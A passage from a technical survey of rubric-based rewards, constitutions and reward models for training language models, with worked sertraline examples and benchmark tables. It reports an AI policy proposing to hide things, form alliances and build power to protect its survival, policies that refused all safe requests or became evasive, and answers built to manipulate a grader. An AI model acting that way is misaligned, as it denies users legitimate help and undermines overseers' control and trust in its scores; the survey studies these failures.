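Here *w*ₖ is the weight of criterion *k*, and *μ*ₖ is its edge, meaning how strongly its verdicts lean towards the better answer on average. *V* is the variance of the criteria's weighted errors taken together. Take *m* criteria with equal weights, the same edge *μ* and the same error variance *σ*², and let the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*. The fraction in the bound becomes:

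(*μ*² ÷ *σ*²) × *m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If the errors are independent, 20 criteria count as 20 independent criteria. If the correlation between errors is 0.5, four criteria count as only 1.6 independent ones, 20 count as 1.9, and no number counts as more than two. A long rubric can therefore provide very little evidence. The bound also assumes that every criterion has a positive edge. A criterion that favours worse answers reduces the sum in the numerator, even if it sounds sensible.

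### Testing and revising the criteria

Shen and colleagues built a refinement procedure around these requirements. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "discusses withdrawal" into "names common symptoms" and "says when they usually begin".

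Two filters then remove any criterion that repeats another and any that favours answers from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those from GPT-4o. The second filter is a crude test of whether a criterion points the right way, and it could remove a good criterion for brevity if the weaker model wrote shorter replies. The procedure stops after 15 rejected proposals, by which time the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20. Finally, the method gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to be correlated. On JudgeBench with GPT-4o, accuracy was 70.0% with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from a language model and 73.3% with these correlation-aware weights.

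The gains depended heavily on the sample answers. When all of them came from GPT-4o, accuracy with equal weights fell from 70.0% to 57.4%. Yang and colleagues also tested the equal-weight version, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the rubrics, and found almost no benefit. It averaged 71.6% over nine test sets, against 71.1% for rubrics written in one go. It helped on reasoning and mathematics but reduced accuracy on safety from 86% to 76%. Less varied sample answers may partly explain these results.

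Yang and colleagues' own method, Rubrics on Trial, tests each proposed criterion by how it affects answers. Suppose the criterion is "lists at least three withdrawal symptoms". A model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible to make it fail. If a judge prefers the original, the criterion seems to help. But deleting the symptoms leaves the answer incomplete, so almost any criterion could pass this test.

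The model therefore also writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion. This answer might name the two most common symptoms and tell the patient to report anything unusual. The model then adds a third symptom so that the answer meets the criterion. The criterion is kept only if the judge prefers the version that meets it in both pairs. In this example, the third symptom may not improve the answer.

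With both tests, the method averaged 79.2% over the nine sets. It averaged 76.1% without the second pair, and 74.3% when the judge compared the texts of the rubrics instead of answers. Another experiment shows that it can be hard to judge a rubric from its text. The researchers had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics. On HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better version 40% of the time when it compared the texts and 91% of the time when it compared answers that followed each version.

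Policies trained with better rubrics also scored higher, though by smaller margins. Arena-Hard compares chatbots' replies to difficult requests. On its style-corrected score, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 53.4 before training, 55.2 after training with rubrics written in one go, and 57.9 after training with Rubrics on Trial. For the newer Qwen3-4B, the three scores were 72.2, 73.6 and 74.8.

### From verdicts to a score

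The usual score is a weighted share of the points available. Gunjal and colleagues include faults by giving points for avoiding them:

score = Σ |*w*ⱼ| *v*ⱼ ÷ Σ |*w*ⱼ|

The verdict *v*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a fault, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a new rubric for the sertraline question has weights of 5, 3, 2 and −4:

| Criterion | Weight | Points if the fault is absent | Points if the fault is present |
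|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against stopping suddenly and refers the patient to the prescriber | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that the dose comes down in steps | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Names common withdrawal symptoms | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault: sets an exact schedule without knowing the dose | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **12/14 = 0.86** | **8/14 = 0.57** |

HealthBench instead subtracts points for faults and divides by the total points possible for positive criteria only. The same two answers then score 8/10 = 0.8 and 4/10 = 0.4, and a bad enough answer can score below zero. For any one prompt, the two conventions rank answers identically, because each score is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant. If the update divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are also the same. Without that division, the first convention gives smaller updates on prompts whose faults carry a lot of weight.

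Gunjal and colleagues' formula works only if faults are worded so that "yes" is good, as in "avoids misinformation". But they instruct the rubric writer to begin faults with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", which makes "yes" bad. A developer who reuses those instructions has to reverse those verdicts before adding them up.

The judge can also read the whole weighted list and give one rating from 1 to 10. This takes one call to the judge and avoids choosing numbers for the weights, but the trade-offs between criteria are hidden inside the judge model. With 16 rollouts and only ten possible ratings, some rollouts must also tie.

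Gunjal and colleagues compared the two in their main experiment, which used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science ones, both using reference answers. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. For the summed version, they set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for faults.

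They compared both versions with the untrained model, its instruction-tuned sibling, a judge's rating without a rubric, a rating against the reference answer, and a rubric of four general criteria shared by all prompts. Letting the judge weigh the list worked best overall. Its relative gain over the rating without a rubric was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Its lead over the rating against a reference answer was small. The shared rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones, which the team attributes to its omission of requirements and common errors particular to each prompt.

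GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. This is less of a concern for the GPQA gain because that test has an answer key. Rubrics also helped when the judge was small. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the scores were almost equal, at 25.0% and 24.9%.

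The weights themselves made little difference. In a further test on HealthBench, the team removed parts of the rubrics:

| Rubric | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 37.2% |
| Without importance labels | 38.8% |
| Without faults | 37.2% |
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |

Removing the importance labels slightly raised the score, and removing the criteria that describe faults did not change it. Gunjal and colleagues suspect those criteria didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The complete recipe scored 37.2% here, but what seems to be the same recipe scored 35.9% in their earlier comparison, so differences of about a point may be noise. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score by more than that, which suggests that coverage mattered more than weighting.

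Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also criticize fixed weights in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. They sorted HealthBench's criteria under its five headings and trained on one heading at a time. Compared with the usual weighted sum, this raised scores by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Qwen3 models of four sizes. They argue that averaging shrinks the differences between rollouts, and they measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined score against 0.16 to 0.20 for single headings. But their update divides by the group's standard deviation, which restores the spread, so the smaller differences alone can't explain the gain. Averaging also lets good and bad verdicts cancel out, and training on one heading at a time prevents that across headings.

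### Essential criteria and checks in code

In a weighted sum, points from other criteria can outweigh a serious failure. In the sertraline example, an answer that omits the warning but gets everything else right scores 9/14 = 0.64, which is higher than the score for the answer that gives the warning but invents a schedule.

Yu and colleagues prevent this by marking some criteria as essential. An answer that fails one of them, or only partly meets two or more, gets a total reward of zero. Other answers keep their weighted sum. This rule can also remove useful information, because if every rollout fails, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

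RLR3 also decides for each criterion whether code can check it. The method trains models on questions about images, where about 61% of the criteria concern something definite, such as a number, a time or a position. For these, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. A judge model scores the remaining criteria. Neither model sees the image, because either might otherwise work out the solution itself and credit an answer that didn't include it.

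Yu and colleagues tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately defective answers. Some gave no final answer and some tried to manipulate the scoring:

| Setup | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Credit wrongly given: no final answer | Credit wrongly given: manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Correct values visible to the extracting model | 94.6% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
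| No check in code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 21.2% |

The three setups look interchangeable on ordinary answers and differ only on answers with defects that training could reinforce. Nearly a fifth of the manipulation attempts fooled even the full method. Across 15 benchmarks, policies trained with RLR3 scored on average 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than policies whose reward came only from checking the final answer. That comparison covers the whole method, including the gate, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the code.

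Checking answers with code also produces errors. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that rule-based checkers are right at least 99% of the time when they accept a mathematical answer, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of correct answers, because people can write the same answer in many ways. A rule that searched for the word "prescriber" would reject a sertraline answer that sends the patient to "the doctor who started you on it". Yu and colleagues therefore use code only for values it can compare directly and leave questions of meaning to the judge.

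### Different answers with the same total

A sum also doesn't show which criteria an answer met. With equal weights, an answer that misses only the easiest of three criteria gets the same score as one that misses only the hardest. Yazdani and colleagues' method, Rubric Response Theory, distinguishes between such answers using item response theory, which examiners use to estimate a student's ability from which questions the student got right and wrong.

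Each answer has an unknown quality *z*, and each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The chance that an answer meets the criterion is:

P(meets it) = Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when quality matches difficulty. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all the verdicts, given the prior assumption that qualities are normally distributed around zero. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the prompt and the text of the criterion, and the method updates it with new verdicts as the policy changes.

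Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, every discrimination is 1, and the starting distribution has a variance of 1. An answer that misses only the hardest criterion gets a reward of 0.34, while one that misses only the easiest gets 0.25. But with the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model and equal discriminations, the two answers would still get the same reward.

In training, the method raised the share of criteria that Qwen3.5-4B met by 1.7 points compared with summed weights, averaged across four datasets. For two other policies, the changes were only −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each figure comes from a single training run. The estimates can also be used to reduce judging, because the judge can skip criteria that nearly all current rollouts are expected to pass or nearly all are expected to fail, which provide little information. With only half the criteria judged, Qwen3.5-4B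 still came within 0.1 points of ordinary training on complete rubrics.

The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. A criterion's influence on the reward depends on its discrimination, which is how well its verdict indicates that quality, rather than on how much the developer wants it to count, as in an ordinary rubric. If warm answers about sertraline tend to be vague, a criterion for warmth will seem a poor guide to how answers do on the other criteria, and it will have little influence on the reward even if the developer considers warmth essential.

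## Constitutions, shared rubrics and reward models that write their own criteria

Warmth may matter in every answer to a worried patient. A developer could write a criterion for it into thousands of rubrics, or state the principle once and have a model work out what it requires for each prompt. Stating it once saves work and gives every prompt the same starting point, but "be warm" doesn't settle whether a kind but vague answer is better than a dry but detailed one. Developers still have to turn the principle into judgments of particular answers. Some do this when they label the reward model's training data, and others do it each time they score an answer.

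### Principles that label the training data

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful answers without human labels showing which answers were harmful. Instead, they wrote 16 principles about harm, many of them variations on one idea, and called the list a constitution.

The method has two stages. In the first, the team gave a model trained only to be helpful prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommended an app. The team then drew a principle at random and had the model use it to criticise and rewrite its answer. The new answer advised against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy. The team repeated this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

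In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, reads the conversation, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and chooses between the answers as a multiple-choice question. Under one principle, the better answer is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model's probability for each answer becomes the label. The team mixed these labels with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and trained one reward model on the mixture.

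That reward model reads only the prompt and the answer when it scores a rollout. The constitution shaped its training data but is not one of its inputs, so this is a single reward model like those described earlier. Someone who changes a principle has to relabel the pairs and retrain the network before the change affects any score.

The drawn principle is also a hidden context in the sense of Siththaranjan and colleagues, since it affects the label but is not given to the reward model. Suppose that a stern answer has a 90% chance of being better than a gentle one under a principle about harm, and a 30% chance under a principle about politeness. If each principle applies to half of many similar pairs, the reward model learns to predict 60%, which corresponds to a gap of log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the stern answer. Two principles that each gave it 60% would produce the same gap, so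 nobody can tell from the score whether the principles agreed. Even so, Bai and colleagues found that drawing from all 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout.

Other choices affected the reward without appearing in the constitution. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1, and the trained policies gave more extreme answers, so the team limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. This caps the target reward gap between two answers at 0.41, even when one is dangerous and the other is clearly safe.

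Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the team had told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explain an objection over answers that dodge the question, whereas the older human labels probably rewarded dodging. With too much training, the new policies became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

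### One principle or many

If a model interprets the principles anyway, the developer may not need a long list of them. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* by training two reward models on the same questions and answer pairs, changing only the principles the feedback model used. One set of principles was written to discourage five specific traits: a stated desire for power, a stated desire for self-preservation, a stated desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. The other set consisted of nine wordings of the idea that an AI should do what is best for humanity.

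The general wordings did nearly as well on some traits and worse on others, especially self-identity, where the reward model chose the safer answer in nearly 60% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that it is harder to see how an AI's claim to an identity bears on the good of humanity, a connection that a specific principle supplies. On these traits, the general wordings worked only in the largest model tested, with 175 billion parameters, although smaller ones learned to recognise ordinary harmful answers fairly well. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is no longer much of a guide to the size needed.

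The general principle was also less general than it sounds. Several of its nine wordings refer to whether an AI puts humanity ahead of "its own interests", which comes close to naming the traits in the test. The experiment therefore compares two levels of detail and doesn't show what a principle that mentioned only the good of humanity would achieve.

A general principle can still cover cases its writers never listed. The team used the general wordings to train another reward model on 97,706 broader questions about AI behaviour. It identified ordinary harmful answers, such as toxic or illegal advice, better than a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harm, even though the team had not chosen the training questions for that purpose.

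The team then trained policies against these rewards. With the general principle alone, the policy improved for about 250 steps and then became evasive. After the team added human comparisons of helpfulness to the reward model's training data, the policy was as helpful as one trained with the 2022 method and nearly as harmless. It also expressed far less desire for power or survival. The team asked both policies what they would do to protect something essential to their survival. In typical answers, the policy trained with the 2022 method suggested hiding it, making alliances and "building up my own power", while the new policy ruled out deception and harm.

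The evasive policy scored as the safest of all on an automatic measure of harm, but crowdworkers marked it down because they had been instructed to penalise evasion. The constitution didn't settle whether refusing to engage counts as good for humanity, and the answer depended on that instruction.

Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem because the AI decides what "good for humanity" means, and its interpretation will vary with language, culture and era in ways that presumably depend on its training text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal interpretation, adds that such a bias may be hard to notice before the system is used. Specific principles leave less room for interpretation, but only for the harms they name.

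### Rules that stay in the score

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI objected both to vague principles and to training a reward model on them. They point out that an instruction to choose the less harmful answer leaves the AI to decide what is harmful. Even when the rules are precise, a reward model can fail to learn them. The team gave annotators detailed guidelines for rating answers, trained a reward model on the ratings, and trained a policy against it. The first policy refused every safe request in the test set because the reward model had not learned that refusing could be wrong. The annotators' data contained too few low-ranked refusals of safe requests.

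Their alternative keeps the rules in use during scoring. A written policy first assigns each request to one of three kinds of response: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for subjects such as self-harm, or compliance. For each kind, the team lists simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The system multiplies these probabilities, and a few others derived from them, by weights and adds the result to the score of an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

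total reward = reward model's score + Σ *w*ᵢ*φ*ᵢ

Here *φ*ᵢ is one of the probabilities and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The team does not choose the weights by hand. It generates four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, one ideal and the others faulty in known ways, and adjusts the weights until the total reward puts them in the right order. For each pair, the loss is:

loss = max(0, 1 + total for the worse answer − total for the better answer)

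The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks for something the written policy forbids:

| Answer | Reward model | Refuses (weight 5) | Judgmental (weight −2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the harmful instructions | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Refuses and criticises the user | 0.8 | +5 | −2 | 3.8 |
| Refuses briefly and politely | 0.5 | +5 | 0 | 5.5 |

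The reward model on its own ranks the answers in the wrong order because it was trained only on helpfulness. Adding the rules reverses the order, and every gap between scores is at least 1, so these weights need no further adjustment. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop because there are only about 20 for each kind of response. The team needed human labels for only 518 answers, which it used to improve the grading model's instructions.

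In the main comparison, researchers who knew the written policy judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them:

| Reward used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score is a harmonic mean, which is high only if both percentages are high. The policy trained with rules produced slightly more unsafe content than the one trained with human labels and far fewer needless refusals. Its lead over the helpfulness-only policy looks small here but was much wider on unsafe prompts from a public collection of real conversations. The helpfulness-only policy avoided unsafe content there 69% of the time, the policy trained with rules 96%, and the one trained with human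 labels 99.8%, by the team's own automatic measure.

The comparison between rules and human labels changes both who judges the answers and whether the judgments pass through a reward model, so it can't show how much the second change contributed. A separate test gives more direct evidence of the value of editable text. A reward model trained on outdated safety data had made policies refuse too much. The team added the rules to its score without retraining it, and the new policy was safer and refused 10% fewer safe requests.

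The grading model still has to apply the rules correctly. The smallest grader judged the statements correctly 44% of the time and the largest 94%. Policies trained with weaker graders refused safe requests more often.

These rules amount to a shared rubric for each kind of response. They suit refusals because a developer can describe a good refusal in advance, but they would help little in choosing between A and B on the sertraline question. The written policy would presumably require compliance, and the statements for that case cover, among other things, whether the answer is complete and accurate. They don't mention withdrawal symptoms, so the choice would depend mostly on the grader's idea of completeness and on the helpfulness reward model.

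Shan and Shao group Deliberative Alignment, a later OpenAI method, with Constitutional AI because both apply a fixed set of principles to every prompt. Moonshot AI moves a step away from this by using different rubrics for different kinds of task.

### Reward models that write their own principles

A generative reward model can go further and write new principles whenever it scores. This helps only if the principles are good. In a preliminary experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, measured how often two language models identified the better answer with different principles in front of them:

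| Principles | GPT-4o, difficult chats | GPT-4o, following instructions | Gemma 2 27B, difficult chats | Gemma 2 27B, following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 56.0% | 59.1% | 56.1% |
| Written by the same model | 75.9% | 55.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o, then filtered | 77.8% | 57.5% | 68.0% | 57.3% |

In three of the four columns, a model's own principles made its judgments slightly worse. Filtered principles always helped, but the filter kept only those that had led to the correct verdict, so it works only when the correct verdict is already known. The experiment shows that useful principles exist and that these models did not reliably find them.

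The team, most of whom worked at DeepSeek, therefore trained a model to find them. DeepSeek-GRM starts from Gemma 2 27B and is trained in two stages. It reads a prompt and any number of answers, writes principles suited to them, criticises each answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

The first is rejective fine-tuning. An existing model made several attempts at each example in a collection of preference data, writing principles, critiques and scores each time. The team discarded attempts that gave the top score to the wrong answer, and dropped examples that every attempt got right, since they were too easy. The model then learned to imitate the remaining attempts. For hard examples, the team sometimes told the model which answer was best. This produced more usable attempts, but in some of them, especially on reasoning tasks, the critique took a shortcut to the answer the model had been given.

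The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which the reward model is the policy. It receives +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer that the data marks as best, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer to rate, the score has to match the known rating. This reward doesn't measure the principles, so a strange principle is rewarded as much as a sensible one if both lead to the right choice. The text may therefore be a poor explanation of the score even when the score is right. But the principles do contribute to accuracy, since removing them lowered the model's average on four sets of tests from 69.9 to 67.5.

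At scoring time, the model can judge the same answers many times, writing different principles each time, and add up the scores. A second reward model, which the team calls a meta reward model, can first remove the judgments that look unreliable. Here is how four judgments of the sertraline answers might turn out, again with invented scores:

| Principles in the sample | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
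| Safety and completeness | 7 | 8 |
| Warmth and clarity | 9 | 6 |
| Medical accuracy | 6 | 8 |
| Usefulness to an anxious reader | 8 | 7 |
| **Sum of all four** | **30** | **29** |
| **Sum if the filter keeps the first and third** | **13** | **16** |

If the filter had kept the second and fourth judgments, A would have won by 17 to 13. The filter can therefore determine how much warmth counts. It is an ordinary scalar model trained to predict whether a set of principles and critiques led to the correct choice, so a reader can see which judgments it removed but not why.

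Adding scores also makes ties between rollouts less common, since 32 judgments give totals anywhere from 32 to 320.

The team compared DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar reward model that it trained from the same base model on all the compatible data:

| | Reward Bench | PPE, human preferences | PPE, checkable answers | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
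| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgments | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| The same, with the filter | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The single judgment in this table comes from always choosing the most likely next word. Voting requires random sampling, and with that sampling one judgment averaged 67.9, slightly below the scalar model. Voting over eight judgments raised the average to 70.6, and over 32 to 71.0. A scalar model can't improve this way because it returns the same number every time.

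In the notation of Shan and Shao, the reward is an average over all the rubrics the model might write for a prompt, and each judgment samples one of them. Taking more samples reduces the error from an unlucky choice of rubric but not an error that all the samples share, which may be why the gain from 8 to 32 samples was so small.

The scalar model beat even the filtered version on both PPE tests. This complicates a finding in the survey of reward models by Liu and colleagues that generative reward models typically do better than scalar ones built from the same base in some reasoning tasks. Liu and colleagues also warn that accuracy at choosing between answers may not predict how well a reward works in training. Liu, Wang and colleagues left the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, so their results show that it can judge answers but not whether it trains better policies.

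### Criteria for each pair of answers

A reward model that generates its own principles gives developers no stable text to edit. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenRS, a system from Alibaba that provides such a text in the form of a meta-rubric, a written guide to making rubrics. The guide sets out which kinds of criteria to use, how to weight them and which failures to treat as unacceptable. An unmodified language model applies it to two answers at a time.

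The model first lists the important differences between the answers, then uses the meta-rubric to write weighted criteria about those differences. For each criterion *k*, it gives a verdict *v*ₖ from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to +2 (much better). Ordinary code then combines the verdicts:

score = Σ *w*ₖ*v*ₖ ÷ Σ *w*ₖ

Separate checks cover requirements that can be judged from one answer alone, such as a word limit. Each check adds a fixed amount to the reward if the answer passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails.

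Comparing every pair in a group of 16 rollouts would take 120 comparisons. OpenRS instead picks one rollout at random as an anchor and compares the other 15 with it. Take the four sertraline answers from earlier and let the anchor be C, which gives the warning and nothing else. With invented weights and verdicts, A might score:

- tone (weight 2): +2
- advice on reducing the dose (weight 3): +1
- total: (4 + 3) ÷ 5 = 1.4

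B and C are both dry, so the criteria for that pair might leave tone out:

- advice on reducing the dose (weight 3): +2
- withdrawal symptoms (weight 3): +2
- urgent signs (weight 2): +1
- total: (6 + 6 + 2) ÷ 8 = 1.75

A gets credit for its warmth, but B is not penalized for lacking it. The update then subtracts the same group mean from both scores, even though they are based on different criteria. A different anchor could reveal other differences and change the gap between A and B. A per-prompt specification avoids this by scoring every rollout on the same criteria.

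The meta-rubric stays fixed while the system scores answers, but a language model helped write it. The model started from an expert's draft and proposed additions, deletions and changes. A larger model used each revised version to judge about 2,000 pairs of answers with human labels, and the search kept the four versions whose judgments matched the labels most often. The editing model received only the overall accuracy, not the pairs. For particular subjects, experts then looked at errors on labelled examples and approved further changes. The general part of the meta-rubric is therefore readable text shaped partly by preference data, much as a reward model's weights are.

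The search mattered a great deal, as Jia and colleagues found when they changed one part of the system at a time. These are the results on RewardBench 2, a broad test of reward models, and on Chinese-language pairs from PPE:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| No list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
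| Each answer scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Meta-rubric as first drafted | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Criteria written after seeing both answers did better than criteria written from the prompt alone. This is some evidence against fixing a specification in advance, though the test was to choose between two answers, which suits a system that tailors its criteria to the pair. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that a judge that reads both answers first may form a preference, which could influence the criteria it then writes.

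Across four benchmarks, OpenRS averaged 89.4, compared with 84.3 for the best version of Skywork-Reward-V2, but its judge had 235 billion parameters and the Skywork model had 8 billion. When both were based on Qwen3-8B, OpenRS led by 82.6 to 77.6. The best Skywork model, which is the same size but based on Llama, scored 1.7 points higher than this smaller version of OpenRS. The smaller judge was especially poor at checking precise instructions, with an accuracy of 27%.

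Unlike the DeepSeek-GRM study, this one also trained policies. The team kept the starting policy and the training data fixed and changed only the reward:

| Test of the trained policy | Scalar reward model | OpenRS, scoring answers separately | OpenRS, comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
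| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (facts) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| **Average** | **68.4** | **69.4** | **71.3** |

JudgeMark-v2 accounts for about 72% of the total gain and IFScale for most of the rest. The emotional understanding score fell slightly, and the other two scores barely changed. OpenRS therefore trained a better policy on average, but mostly because of gains on two benchmarks. The experiment covered only one policy and one scalar reward model.

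### A policy that judges its own answers

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a generative reward model that replaced DeepSeek's scalar ones. The company prepared training data guided by rubrics and used reinforcement learning to train the policy network itself both to write answers and to judge them.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for the design. The network can use its reasoning ability when it judges, which the company says makes the scores very robust, and it needs only a small, varied set of human annotations. The first reason has some outside support, since Liu and colleagues found in their survey that language models that reason better also tend to judge better, especially in mathematics and code. But tasks in those fields mostly have checkable answers, and DeepSeek uses this reward model for tasks that don't.

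One of the leading open-weight developers has given up scalar reward models, but the passage describing the change gives too little evidence to settle the question. It contains no ablation (a run in which the team swapped this reward for a scalar one and left everything else alone) and no measurements of how robust the scores are.

The finished model's benchmark results don't supply the missing evidence either, because several changes could explain a better score. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other areas, using rule-based checks where it could, and then trained one model to imitate more than ten of them. It also changed the architecture and the earlier training data.

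A shared network can also grade its own errors as correct. Suppose the policy has wrongly learned that patients can safely stop sertraline within a few days. It may write this in an answer and then, as judge, mark the answer as accurate. A separate judge may or may not make the same mistake. Each update also changes the judge along with the policy, so the grading standard can drift during training. A rubric can protect against the factual error if it includes the need to reduce the dose gradually, because the judge then only has to compare the answer with the rubric.

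The protection DeepSeek's rubrics give depends on what they contain, and the passage doesn't specify who wrote them or whether each prompt has its own. If each prompt has its own rubric, fixed before training, the design is a per-prompt specification with the policy as its judge. If the rubrics are broad, most of the standard is in the network's weights, as in a single reward model.

Other developers have not all followed. The system behind GLM-5, released the same year, still includes trained outcome reward models.

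## Testing which reward trains the better model

DeepSeek's results don't provide a fair test of a reward, which would change only the reward between runs. Every run would start from the same policy and use the same prompts, optimiser and number of updates. The same network should also do the scoring, because otherwise a rubric may look like a better design than a reward model only because a larger network applies it.

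An ideal experiment would build four rewards from the same network: a single trained reward model, a judge with no written criteria, a judge with a shared rubric, and a judge with a rubric for each prompt. Comparing the training runs would show the effect of each change. The experiments below each cover part of this design. Several keep the judge fixed and change only what it reads, but the two that include a single reward model build it from a different, smaller network than the judge.

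### A reward model against rubrics

Weng and colleagues score each answer in three ways, always on a scale from 0 to 1. The rubric score *r* is the weighted average from the sertraline example. For the overall score *g*, the judge rates the whole answer from 0 to 10 without a rubric, and the system divides by ten. The code score *c* is the share of executable checks that the answer passes. The reward is:

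reward = (*r* + *c* + *αg*) ÷ (2 + *α*)

For a prompt with no executable checks, the reward is (*r* + *αg*) ÷ (1 + *α*). During training, the weight *α* on the overall score *g* falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps. The team argues that early rollouts differ a lot in overall quality, while later ones are so alike that an overall score hardly separates them.

Suppose the judge likes the warmth of answer A and gives it 9 out of 10 overall, against 7 for answer B:

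| | Rubric | Overall | Reward at the start | Reward at step 400 | Reward at step 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| **B** | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

B's lead grows from 0.1 to 0.4 because the judge's unwritten preference for A gradually stops counting. A single code check can have a much larger effect because it weighs as much as the whole rubric. If the patient had asked for fewer than 150 words and only A complied, A would start with 0.80 and B with 0.53.

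To compare rewards, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B several times on about 13,000 prompts for instruction following, writing and decision support. One run used the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. IFEval and IFBench use code to check whether answers obey explicit instructions, and GPT-4.1 grades the texts in WritingBench. The last column shows how well each reward ranks answers on RewardBench 2:

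| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench | Average | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 | 40.3 | – |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 17.9 | 58.7 | 44.2 | 84.1 |
| Rubrics | 64.7 | 18.9 | 57.9 | 47.2 | 77.0 |
| Rubrics and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 84.7 |
| Rubrics, overall score and code | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 | 49.9 | 85.1 |

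The policy trained with rubrics alone scored an average of 3.0 points higher than the one trained with Skywork. Nearly all of that lead came from IFEval. On WritingBench, the Skywork policy scored 0.8 points higher.

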